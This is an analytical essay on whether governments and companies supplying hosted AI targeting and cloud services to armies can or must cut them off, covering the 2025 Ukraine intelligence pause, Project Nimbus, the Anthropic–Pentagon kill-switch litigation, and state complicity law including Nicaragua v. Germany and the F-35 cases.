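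American officials also said they were still sharing information that helped Ukraine defend itself, and that Starlink satellite internet was still working (Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing*). If that is accurate, the US government was trying to stop support for strikes while leaving warnings in place. It is hard to judge from outside how well it separated the two, since the same picture of a Russian column can serve either purpose.

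Talks in Saudi Arabia ended the pause. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States said it would resume intelligence sharing immediately. According to the Belfer Center (2025), a Harvard research institute, sharing was reportedly restored within days. It is unclear which day the imagery accounts were restored.

Evidence of the pause's effect on the battlefield is limited. Ukrainian forces had used the images to track Russian troops and assess damage after strikes, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2025). According to an analysis from Carleton University in Canada, the pause "significantly diminished" Ukraine's ability to make precision strikes and follow Russian movements. That is plausible, but the claim comes without counts of missed targets or cancelled strikes. Russian troops retook the town of Sudzha in Russia's Kursk region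 in mid-March. They had already been attacking Ukraine's supply roads there for weeks, so the pause can't explain the whole Ukrainian retreat, though it may have made it worse.

### A contract that forbids suspension

A buyer can try in advance to remove the supplier's discretion to cut off a service. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government for an initial seven years. In October 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including what they described as a finalised version of the contract. The Wire republished the investigation, including the contract's main terms.

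The companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service or their policies change later. If they restrict it, they face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The officials who drafted these terms worried that a foreign court might order the companies to cut off service, or that employees and shareholders might pressure them to do so. Another reported clause obliges the companies to warn Israel secretly, through coded payments, if a court orders them to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to disclose the order.

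Google called the accusations false and said that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract" (Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*). That doesn't fully answer the report, which relies partly on a document described as the finalised contract, and Google declined to say which demands it had accepted. It had earlier said that Nimbus was not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" (KQED). Amazon said that it doesn't discuss customers without their consent and has no "visibility into their workloads". Both companies denied evading legal orders, but in these statements neither explicitly denied the ban on suspension. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless, but confirmed that both are bound by "stringent contractual obligations" that protect Israel's vital interests.

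If the reported terms are accurate, they mainly restrict what the companies can do on their own initiative. An American company has to obey a valid American order whatever it has promised a customer, though it might then owe penalties. Officials noted in the leaked documents that the secret warnings "might collide" with American law. But the first cut-off of an Israeli military user came from a company enforcing its own terms, when Microsoft disabled services in September 2025. The Nimbus terms would make a similar step by Google or Amazon a breach of contract. According to the investigation, accepting such conditions helped the two companies beat Microsoft to the deal.

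Google and Amazon have built data centres in Israel, which strengthens the clause because an Israeli court could order local staff to keep them running. In the worked example, a court in C could issue the same kind of order for a service hosted on servers there, though the company could still cut the service off from abroad if it kept remote control.

When reviewing a proposed sale, a licensing office could refuse any contract that prevents the supplier from suspending service on legal or humanitarian grounds. No government is known to have such a rule for cloud services.

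### Whether a supplier can switch off an installed model

Palantir's assurance that Maven has no kill switch rests on the company's word. In 2026 two American courts examined a similar claim about Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use of the models and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable its technology or change the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration two weeks later, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation. He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of the model in an operation abroad.

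Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" once a model runs inside a secure government network, and that its staff can't log in to change it. The running model is static, so a new version has to replace it completely, and the government tests each version before approving it. Anthropic said it could influence the model only before operational deployment. It couldn't enforce its own two limits by technical means, because they were promises in a contract.

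The government gave up most of its original claim. By 24 March, Michael's next declaration discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic "undisputedly" had no such access and ruled that one of the two risk labels was unlawful. Anthropic had an interest in denying that it had a kill switch, but the government had a strong reason to prove otherwise, and the order records no evidence that it did.

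On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other label, which was issued under a different and broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, the judges wrote, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This reasoning doesn't depend on a kill switch. The majority read the law to cover anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract.

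CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way of pressuring suppliers. Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider (Law360).

The courts disagreed about the law, but their rulings are compatible on the facts. A supplier with no connection to an installed model can't stop it but can still influence what the customer gets next. In the worked example, state A therefore can't assume that a company selling the installed version will be able to shut it off. However, the case concerned one supplier's arrangements with its own government, and another company could easily build in an expiry date or a remote link.

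### The case for keeping a switch

A supplier state loses most of its influence over a weapon after delivering it. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution and then cut off support. Iran kept some of them flying for decades with smuggled, salvaged and home-made parts. If the aircraft had depended on a daily connection to an American server, the United States could have made them useless within a day by cutting the connection.

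A service lets the supplier state keep that influence for as long as the contract runs. If A learns in the second year that C's artillery is hitting hospitals, its response can affect the next strike. It can also respond in proportion, by blocking only one brigade or region. The army knows this from the start, so it has a reason to stay within the terms. Governments have often wanted this control over weapons but have had to settle for written promises.

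A supplier state will cut off a service only if it is willing to accept the political consequences. The American government kept approving arms sales to partners while it investigated them for possible violations, so it probably wouldn't cut off their targeting services either. The stronger argument for revocable supply is that it helps governments that do want to act and lets them act quickly.

### The case against it

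An army that has reorganised itself around an AI service can't replace it quickly. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. Sources told Defense One (2026) that replacing Claude would take the Pentagon months, partly because it would have to check that the new models worked as expected. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, despite calling them a national security risk. Civilian agencies moved faster, and the government's personnel office blocked access on the day of the president's order.

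In those cases the customer chose to leave and had a transition period, which an army cut off by its supplier does not get. If C's air defence uses the service to match interceptors to incoming drones, closing the accounts during an attack could kill civilians. If only the artillery uses it, the gunners may keep firing, but less accurately. An official who suspends a service to protect civilians has to ask what the army will do instead.

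Political coercion is the more serious objection, because a supplier that can cut off a service can do so for any purpose. When the United States paused Ukraine's access to Maxar's images in March 2025, nobody in Washington accused Ukraine of using them to bomb civilians. The pause put pressure on Ukraine over negotiations, and access returned once it accepted the American proposal. The power to suspend a licence for foreign policy reasons also allows this kind of pressure. States have always used arms supplies this way, as supporters can point out, but an army with a warehouse of shells has time to argue or look for another supplier, while one that uses a hosted service may lose access at its next login.

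### How buyers have reacted

The third objection is that buyers who fear a kill switch will choose systems without one. After the June 2026 shutdown, a manager at the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world were now wary of depending on AI services that could vanish, and pointed to the rise of sovereign AI (systems that a country can run under its own control). His company sells to those leaders, so this is informed opinion rather than a survey. Rasmus Jarlov, chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee, said in March 2025 that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35 because he feared the United States could disable the aircraft by withholding spare parts. The American office that runs the programme denied that the aircraft had a kill switch but didn't address the concern about parts.

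Europeans' purchases are better evidence than their statements that they worry about being cut off. In May 2025 the German armed forces' IT company, BWI, signed a contract with Google for cloud systems that run in BWI's own data centres, disconnected from the internet. NATO's technology agency bought a similar system from Google that November. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million for sovereign cloud services for EU institutions. The same month the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The court's prosecutor had reportedly lost access to his email because of American sanctions, although Microsoft denied having stopped its services to the court. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, whose models will run on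 infrastructure under French control.

These deals don't prove that the Ukraine pause or any other cut-off drove the buyers away. BWI signed less than three months after the pause, and military procurement usually takes longer than that. Armies also isolate systems to protect classified data, and European governments have worried for years about American access to data held by American companies. The link is clearest for the court, since the sanctions came first.

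Many of these buyers stayed with American suppliers. Germany and NATO both bought Google's software and insisted on running it themselves. Poland signed with Palantir in November 2026, after the June shutdown and the reported new limits on Ukraine's satellite service, with a promise that the supplier couldn't turn the system off. These buyers seem to object more to hosted services than to American technology, and they can afford to run the software themselves. A poorer army without data centres or engineers may have to accept a hosted service that the supplier can turn off, so the control could apply mostly to the buyers with the least choice.

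When a buyer moves to the installed version, the supplier state loses both the ability to cut off the service and the logs it would use to decide when to do so. A government that wants armies to accept hosted services could limit its own power in the licence by listing the grounds for suspension, exempting air defence from any suspension, and promising a few days' notice. But notice gives an army time to move its data elsewhere, as Unit 8200 reportedly did before Microsoft's cut-off. A supplier could reduce that risk by sealing a copy of the logs before it sends the warning, if the contract allows it.

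## Whether the supplier state stays responsible

State A can usually end a hosted service within minutes. If A knows that C's artillery is using the service to shell a town and leaves the service running, it may share legal responsibility for the strikes. The Arms Trade Treaty adds little at this stage, because its prohibitions apply when a state authorises a transfer, and afterwards it only encourages the state to reassess. Three older rules matter more. They forbid a state to help another state break the law, and oblige it to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions and to prevent genocide. These rules don't depend on a control list or on what counts as an export, so they can apply to supplying a list of targets as well as shells.

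### The company's conduct and the state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. Under the articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own ministries, armed forces and agencies. It is responsible for a private company's conduct only in special cases, mainly when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

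If A licenses a company to sell the hosted version to C, A permits the sale but does not instruct the company to make it, so neither the company's service nor C's shelling becomes A's act. But A's officials granted the licence and can withdraw it, and A is responsible for what they do and fail to do.

When a government provides the service itself, by contrast, the help comes directly from the state. Ukraine's satellite images came through an American agency's portal, so every image the agency released was help from the United States. In an intermediate case, suppose A's defence ministry buys the subscription as a gift to C and tells the company which brigades to serve and which areas to search. The company is then probably acting on A's instructions, so its lists would count as A's help.

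Paying for the service would probably not be enough to make the supplier state responsible. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not treat the rebels' violations as American acts, because the United States had not controlled the operations in which they took place.

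### What a state has to know

| Rule | What the state has to know | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid or assistance** (Article 16 of the 2001 articles) | The circumstances of the other state's wrongful act; on some views it must also intend to help | Not give the help |
| **Duty to ensure respect** (Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions) | Disputed; on the wider view, a foreseeable risk of violations is enough | Not assist violations; on the wider view, also use its influence to prevent them |
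| **Duty to prevent genocide** (Article I of the Genocide Convention) | A serious risk that it knows of or should normally have known of | Use all means reasonably available to it |

Article 16 makes a state responsible if it helps another state commit a wrongful act, knows the circumstances, and would itself break the law by doing the same thing. Attacks on civilians easily meet the last condition because they are illegal for every state.

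Lawyers disagree about whether the assisting state must also want the violation to happen. The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but under the Commission's commentary the state must intend its help to facilitate the wrongful act. Supporters of an intent requirement argue that without it, much ordinary cooperation could become unlawful, because governments constantly trade with, lend to and share intelligence with states that sometimes break the law. Critics reply that hardly any government wants its ally to shell a market, so a rule requiring that intent would almost never apply.

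Harriet Moynihan took a middle position in a 2016 paper for Chatham House, a London think tank. She argued that a state has the required intent if it is virtually certain its help will be used unlawfully, even if it hopes otherwise. Marko Milanovic, who has written on intelligence sharing, would extend this to a state that deliberately avoids finding out.

Suppose A knows that C's gunners have hit hospitals three times with the help of the service, and keeps the service running because A needs C's port. A does not want hospitals hit. If Article 16 requires that A intend to help C commit the unlawful attacks, A is not responsible, but on Moynihan's view it probably is.

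Germany took a strict view when Nicaragua accused it of complicity over its arms supplies to Israel. In its 2024 pleading, published by the German Foreign Office, it argued that the claim failed on the most basic prerequisites for aid and assistance. Participants at a December 2025 seminar complained that some governments, particularly Britain, now read "knowledge" in the Arms Trade Treaty more loosely than they did when they negotiated it. Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law* summarises the discussion without attributing individual points.

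The duty to prevent genocide has a lower threshold, as the ICJ's 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre shows. Serbia had supplied the Bosnian Serb army that carried out the killings. The court did not find Serbia complicit, because it was not proved that Serbian leaders knew of the plan for genocide when they gave their help. But it found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, because its leaders should have been aware of the serious risk and did not use their influence. The court also said that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place.

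Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. In April 2024, the ICJ said that this duty applies to every party to the conventions, whether or not it is fighting in the conflict (International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 30 April 2024* (2024)). Germany had argued that any such duty on states outside a conflict does not require them to stop all military support to a state at war. Opinio Juris' *The ICJ's Insufficient Engagement with Germany's Interpretation of the External Dimension* (2024) calls that reading too restrictive and argues that Article 1 imposes a broad duty of due diligence. The United States said in 2016 that it does not accept that Article 1 makes states responsible for getting others to comply.

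The court stated the duty in a few sentences and did not say what a supplier must do to meet it. This matters because most unlawful strikes are not genocide, so Article 1 will often be the only one of the two preventive duties that applies.

### Nicaragua v. Germany

Nicaragua sued Germany at the ICJ on 1 March 2024. It claimed Germany had failed to prevent genocide in Gaza and had helped Israel violate the laws of war, and it asked for emergency orders while the case was pending. On 30 April the court refused by fifteen votes to one. It noted that, by Germany's figures, the value of new licences for Israel had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Germany also said that 98% of the licences granted since 7 October 2023 were for "other military equipment", not weapons of war.

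The court did not dismiss the case, and it reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict. Judge Tladi wrote separately that Germany remained under a continuing duty of due diligence in its arms exports. Judge Cleveland wrote that suppliers must actively find out whether there is a risk that their weapons will be used for violations. These are individual judges' views, but they support the idea that a supplier has to keep checking for that risk.

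Figures on new licences are a poor measure of how much a hosted service is used. If A licensed a one-year subscription in October 2023, its new-licence figures for March 2024 would not include that subscription, though C's army might be uploading video every hour. A court would also need the usage figures.

Nicaragua requested, among other orders, that Germany make sure Israel did not commit serious violations with equipment already delivered. For a hosted service, a government could comply with such an order by telling the company to close the accounts.

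Germany filed objections to the court's jurisdiction on the deadline, 21 October 2025, which suspended the proceedings on the merits. At hearings in September 2026, it asked the judges to throw out the case, arguing that Nicaragua had not taken the proper steps before suing and that much of the claim falls outside the Genocide Convention (van den Berg, 2026, *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case*, Reuters).

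Germany also argues that the court can't judge its conduct without first judging Israel, which is not a party to the case. The ICJ has long declined to decide cases in which the responsibility of an absent state would be the very subject of its ruling. According to a reply in Just Security, the court needs to find only that individual Israelis committed genocide or broke the laws of war, not that Israel is responsible as a state.

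A claim against A over C's strikes would meet the same objection if C were not a party to the case. The objection would be strongest against a claim under Article 16, because A is an accomplice only if C as a state has acted wrongfully. A claim that A failed to prevent crimes by C's gunners could go ahead more easily.

Nicaragua's agent told the judges that Germany had licensed about €1.15 billion of individual exports to Israel between April 2024 and June 2026, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). He added that when Germany stopped approving exports for use in Gaza in August 2025, it let shipments under earlier approvals continue. The German government may describe this differently. The distinction between new and earlier approvals matters for AI services because a freeze on new licences would not affect an existing subscription.

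Reuters expected a ruling on the objections before the end of 2026, and the court does not appear to have issued one by early December. Talmon (2025), in *Nicaragua v. Germany*, predicted a decision in the first half of 2027 and, if the case continues, a final judgment around 2030. Even a clear judgment on continuing supply would therefore come too late to affect services that armies use today.

### The F-35 cases in Britain and the Netherlands

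Campaigners in both countries went to court over parts for F-35 fighters, which reach Israel through a shared supply system. In each case the government had made one general decision that allowed many later deliveries, which is also how a subscription works.

When Britain suspended other licences for Israel because of a clear risk of serious violations, it made an exception for F-35 parts. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, but on 30 June 2025 the High Court refused permission for a full judicial review (UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to export of military parts that might be used by Israel* (2025)). The judges saw the choice as either accepting the exception or leaving the F-35 programme, with all the defence and diplomatic consequences (quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Palestinian NGO Cannot Appeal UK Court Ruling over F-35 Parts to Israel*), and they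 left it to ministers. In November, the Court of Appeal (2025) refused Al-Haq permission to appeal.

So a British government could accept that there was a clear risk, continue the supply for another reason, and win in court. It would find the same exception harder to justify for a hosted service in which each army has its own accounts, because cutting off C would not affect anyone else. If several allies shared a platform for a joint operation, the government could again argue that cutting off C would affect the others. Britain's courts would probably leave that decision to ministers too.

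The Dutch case concerned a 2016 general licence, which had no end date and let F-35 parts go from a Dutch warehouse to Israel without a new licence for each delivery. After Israel's campaign in Gaza began, the minister reviewed the licence and left it in place. Three organisations sued, and on 12 February 2024 an appeal court ordered the government to stop the exports. The minister then changed the licence to exclude Israel.

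The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) overturned that judgment on 3 October 2025. It held that a minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change but does not have to. A minister who does reassess must apply the binding criteria and stop the exports if there is a clear risk of serious violations. It also held that the appeal court should not have judged the risk itself. The Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to make a new assessment, which campaigners could again challenge in court.

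The Procurator General, the court's independent legal adviser, had reached the opposite conclusion on the duty to reassess. According to *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, 2025), he relied on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions as well as the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU rules. Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the judges for focusing on the wording of the rules at the expense of their purpose.

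The Dutch government (2025) told parliament that under the ruling it could not weigh wider foreign policy interests in a voluntary reassessment. It then kept Israel excluded because it thought one month was too short to judge whether a new ceasefire would last. In a second letter, the Dutch government (2025) promised another reassessment within six months, but the outcome is unclear. The decision did not cover exports from the Netherlands to other countries. PAX's *Crucial victory*, a statement by one of the claimants, says that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since February 2024. Seminar participants told the Geneva Academy that parts had continued to flow through the American-run pool.

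Under the Dutch ruling, a government that licenses a hosted service for an unlimited time doesn't have to reassess it, however many lists the company sends. If it does and finds a clear risk, it must stop the service, even if that damages an alliance. A minister who expects a reassessment to find a clear risk therefore has a reason not to order one. The ruling covers licensing duties under the treaty and the EU rules, so complying with it doesn't mean the state has met its other duties towards the people under fire.

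### Whether responsibility continues with the service

Suppose A licenses the company in January, when C's army has a good record. In June, UN investigators report that C's artillery has been shelling markets with the help of the service. If A had sent shells in January, its help would have ended before it knew of any crimes. But the hosted service is still processing C's requests in July, when A knows about the attacks and could shut the service off. Some participants at the Geneva Academy seminar described this as a shift from selling an object to providing a continuous service, which complicates legal ideas of supply and complicity.

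This is a good argument, but in July the help comes from the company, while A only leaves the licence in place. In the Srebrenica case the ICJ said that complicity in genocide requires some positive action, whereas a state can breach the duty to prevent by doing nothing. If the same distinction applies to Article 16, as seems likely, it is hard to treat a government that fails to revoke a licence as an accomplice, and the two preventive duties fit its conduct much better.

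Some later decisions count as positive action. If A renews the licence in August or approves a new round of training for the model, it gives permission again, this time knowing about the markets. A short licence therefore affects A's responsibility as well as its licensing duties. When A's own agency runs the model, A takes positive action each time the model sends C a list.

#### The distance between a list and a strike

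C's officers choose what to hit, and C's guns fire. The Commission's commentary on Article 16 requires help that contributes significantly to the wrongful act, though the help doesn't have to be essential. Whether a targeting service contributes that much depends on what went wrong:

- A commander decides to shell a market to frighten the town. Everyone knows where the market is, so the service contributes little or nothing.
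- The service finds a troop carrier beside a school. The army fires a long barrage that kills far more civilians than the troop carrier could justify. The service supplied the target, so its contribution is significant.
- The service lists a bus as a troop carrier and nobody checks. The service is a cause of the deaths, but C has broken the law only if its officers neglected precautions that they could have taken. A would also have to know about that neglect.

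The human decision therefore weakens the case against A without defeating it.

#### General-purpose tools

Armies also use cloud storage, translation and chatbots that were not built for war. A supplier of such tools usually knows less about the army's purposes, and the tools contribute less to any one strike. A government that allows its companies to sell office software abroad doesn't become responsible for the actions of every army that buys it. This can change once someone shows what the army is doing with the tool, as the Guardian did when it reported how Unit 8200 used Microsoft's storage. From then on, the product's general purpose is a weak excuse for continuing to serve that customer.

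#### What the company knows and the state doesn't

A supplier company may hold detailed logs of how an army uses its service, but its knowledge isn't automatically the state's. Responsibility under Article 16 depends on what A's own officials know. If nobody in A's government has seen the logs, the argument that hosting gives A continuing knowledge fails.

The supplier state can't claim to know nothing, because it also has embassies, intelligence services and UN reports. The duty to prevent genocide extends to risks that a state should normally have known about. If Judge Cleveland is right that suppliers must actively look for risks, a government that could have read the service's logs but never asked for them would have trouble showing that it had met that duty.

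This gives governments an incentive not to read the logs, since a licensing office that reads them gains knowledge that could make its state an accomplice. Ministry lawyers could reasonably advise against collecting the data so that the state keeps a defence under Article 16. Milanovic's inclusion of deliberate ignorance reduces the advantage of not asking, but an outsider would find it hard to prove why a ministry didn't ask.

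A national law could remove much of the incentive to look away by requiring the office to review usage at set intervals, because officials who failed to do so would be breaking their own country's law. Logs can also help a government show that it acted as soon as it learned of a problem.

#### The three versions

The table assumes that A learns in June of serious violations by C's artillery.

| | Company supplies under A's licence | A's own agency supplies |
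|---|---|---|
| **Hosted version** | A should use its power to stop the service; the case for complicity is weak until A renews or widens the licence | A helps C again with every list, so this is among the strongest cases for complicity |
| **Installed version** | A can stop only updates, repairs and retraining; approving them after June is new help | Much the same as supplying a weapon, except that each update is new help |
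| **Analyst version** | As for the hosted version, if A's law covers such reports; if not, A may need a new law or a sanction | A's own staff know what they are sending, so the case for complicity is the strongest |

If C runs its own copy, A has less power to prevent crimes, so the law requires less of it. But this does not make the installed version safe to supply. A has to be more careful in January, when it has the most control.

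Weak licensing law doesn't excuse A either. The preventive duties require a state to use the means reasonably available to it, and a parliament can usually change the law. It is harder to say how soon a court would expect that change.

### When supplying targets makes a state a party to the war

A could become a party to C's war even if every strike it helped with was lawful. Under the laws of war, C's enemy could then target A's soldiers, bases and other military objectives. The UN Charter separately governs whether the enemy may use force against A at all.

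No treaty defines how much support makes a state a party to an armed conflict. Most lawyers agree that selling weapons or giving money does not, but they disagree about supplying live targeting intelligence.

On the narrowest view, an outside state becomes a party to a war between states only when it uses armed force itself. Under this view, sending information is not using force, so A could send C target lists every day and remain outside the war. The line is clear, and governments that support a country under attack have good reason to prefer it. But a state that picks each target for another army would then have the same status as one that sends only humanitarian aid.

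Alexander Wentker, who has written a book on the subject, argues that an outside state becomes a party to the conflict if its contribution is directly connected to the fighting and it coordinates closely with the side it supports. Target lists for particular attacks would probably meet the first condition, but a general briefing on the enemy's economy would not.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar approach to conflicts in which one or more outside states support a government against armed groups. A supporting state becomes a party to the conflict if its support directly affects the enemy's ability to fight, for example by providing intelligence for immediate use in combat. Supplying weapons or money is not enough. The ICRC developed this approach for wars inside a country, and lawyers disagree about whether it can be applied to wars between states.

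Governments have been careful about this line in Ukraine. The German parliament's research service advised in 2022 that Germany could supply weapons and still be sure of staying out of the war, but that this would no longer be certain if it also trained Ukrainian soldiers to use them. That May the Pentagon confirmed that it was giving Ukraine battlefield intelligence but said it took no part in Ukraine's targeting decisions.

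That defence fits the worked example, since C's officers decide what to strike. It is weaker if A's agency sets the minimum score for a target, ranks the targets, and knows that the officers accept nearly all of them within seconds. An automated service also makes the coordination between A and C less visible. A's staff may never speak to the gunners, but the two governments have a standing arrangement to send A's lists to C's guns. On Wentker's test, that arrangement could well be enough.

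If a private company runs the service on its own account, A does not become a party to the conflict merely by licensing it, but the company's staff still face a risk. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, a civilian who passes on tactical targeting information for a specific attack takes a direct part in hostilities and loses protection from attack while doing so. An analyst who sends C's guns the position of a troop carrier seems to fit that description, though an engineer who keeps the servers running for many customers probably does not. The servers could become a lawful target if they contribute effectively to C's military action, even though they are in B, which may not want any involvement in the war.

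The older law of neutrality is more permissive toward private suppliers. Under a 1907 convention, a neutral state need not stop private arms exports or forbid warring states to use its telegraph and telephone cables. Pentagon lawyers concluded in 1999 that the rule on cables covers systems that relay messages but not systems that generate information, such as imaging satellites. A model that finds vehicles in video generates information, so B could rely on the rule more easily for a network cable than for a data centre running the model.

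### What companies are expected to do

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should carry out human rights due diligence. This means identifying, preventing and accounting for harm to people that is connected with their business. The principles are not binding, and they apply whether or not the company's government meets its own duties.

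The Arms Trade Treaty's working group also discussed in 2026 whether an export licence ends this responsibility. The UN human rights office told delegates that a valid licence does not. Governments disagreed about whether the treaty's guidance should cover this, and several feared that new text would duplicate or weaken existing standards. The group recommended more consultations, aimed at a framework for its 2027 meetings. Control Arms wanted a guidance document and objected to consultations with no defined result.

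According to participants at the Geneva Academy seminar, arms companies accept some due diligence on their suppliers but resist it for their customers. The companies say they can't be expected to investigate sovereign states, and that licensing officials already assess the risk. The second argument is somewhat convincing for a shell maker, which knows less than its government about a foreign army. It is much less convincing for a company that hosts a targeting model, because the company can see how the army uses the model and the licensing office usually can't.

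Company managers can also face criminal charges. According to the seminar summary, prosecutors under the statute of the International Criminal Court would have to show that the supplier's help contributed substantially to the crime and that the supplier knew crimes would follow "in the ordinary course of events". Convictions are rare, but Dutch courts jailed the businessman Frans van Anraat for complicity in war crimes because he had sold Iraq the raw material for mustard gas in the 1980s.

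Prosecutors often demand a direct link between a supplier and a particular strike, such as a bomb fragment with a serial number. A targeting list leaves no fragments, but the supplier's log may provide the link. Keeping such logs makes companies easier to prosecute, so they have the same reason as governments to know less about how their services are used. The seminar summary reports that some companies now present due diligence as a defence against criminal charges. That defence could backfire if the company's own review found misuse and the company kept providing the service.

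No court is known to have ruled on a technology company's liability for an army's choice of targets. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft over Israeli military data the company had stored in Europe. The complaint concerns privacy law, and the regulator's response is unclear. If the regulator investigated, it could demand records that Microsoft has not published.
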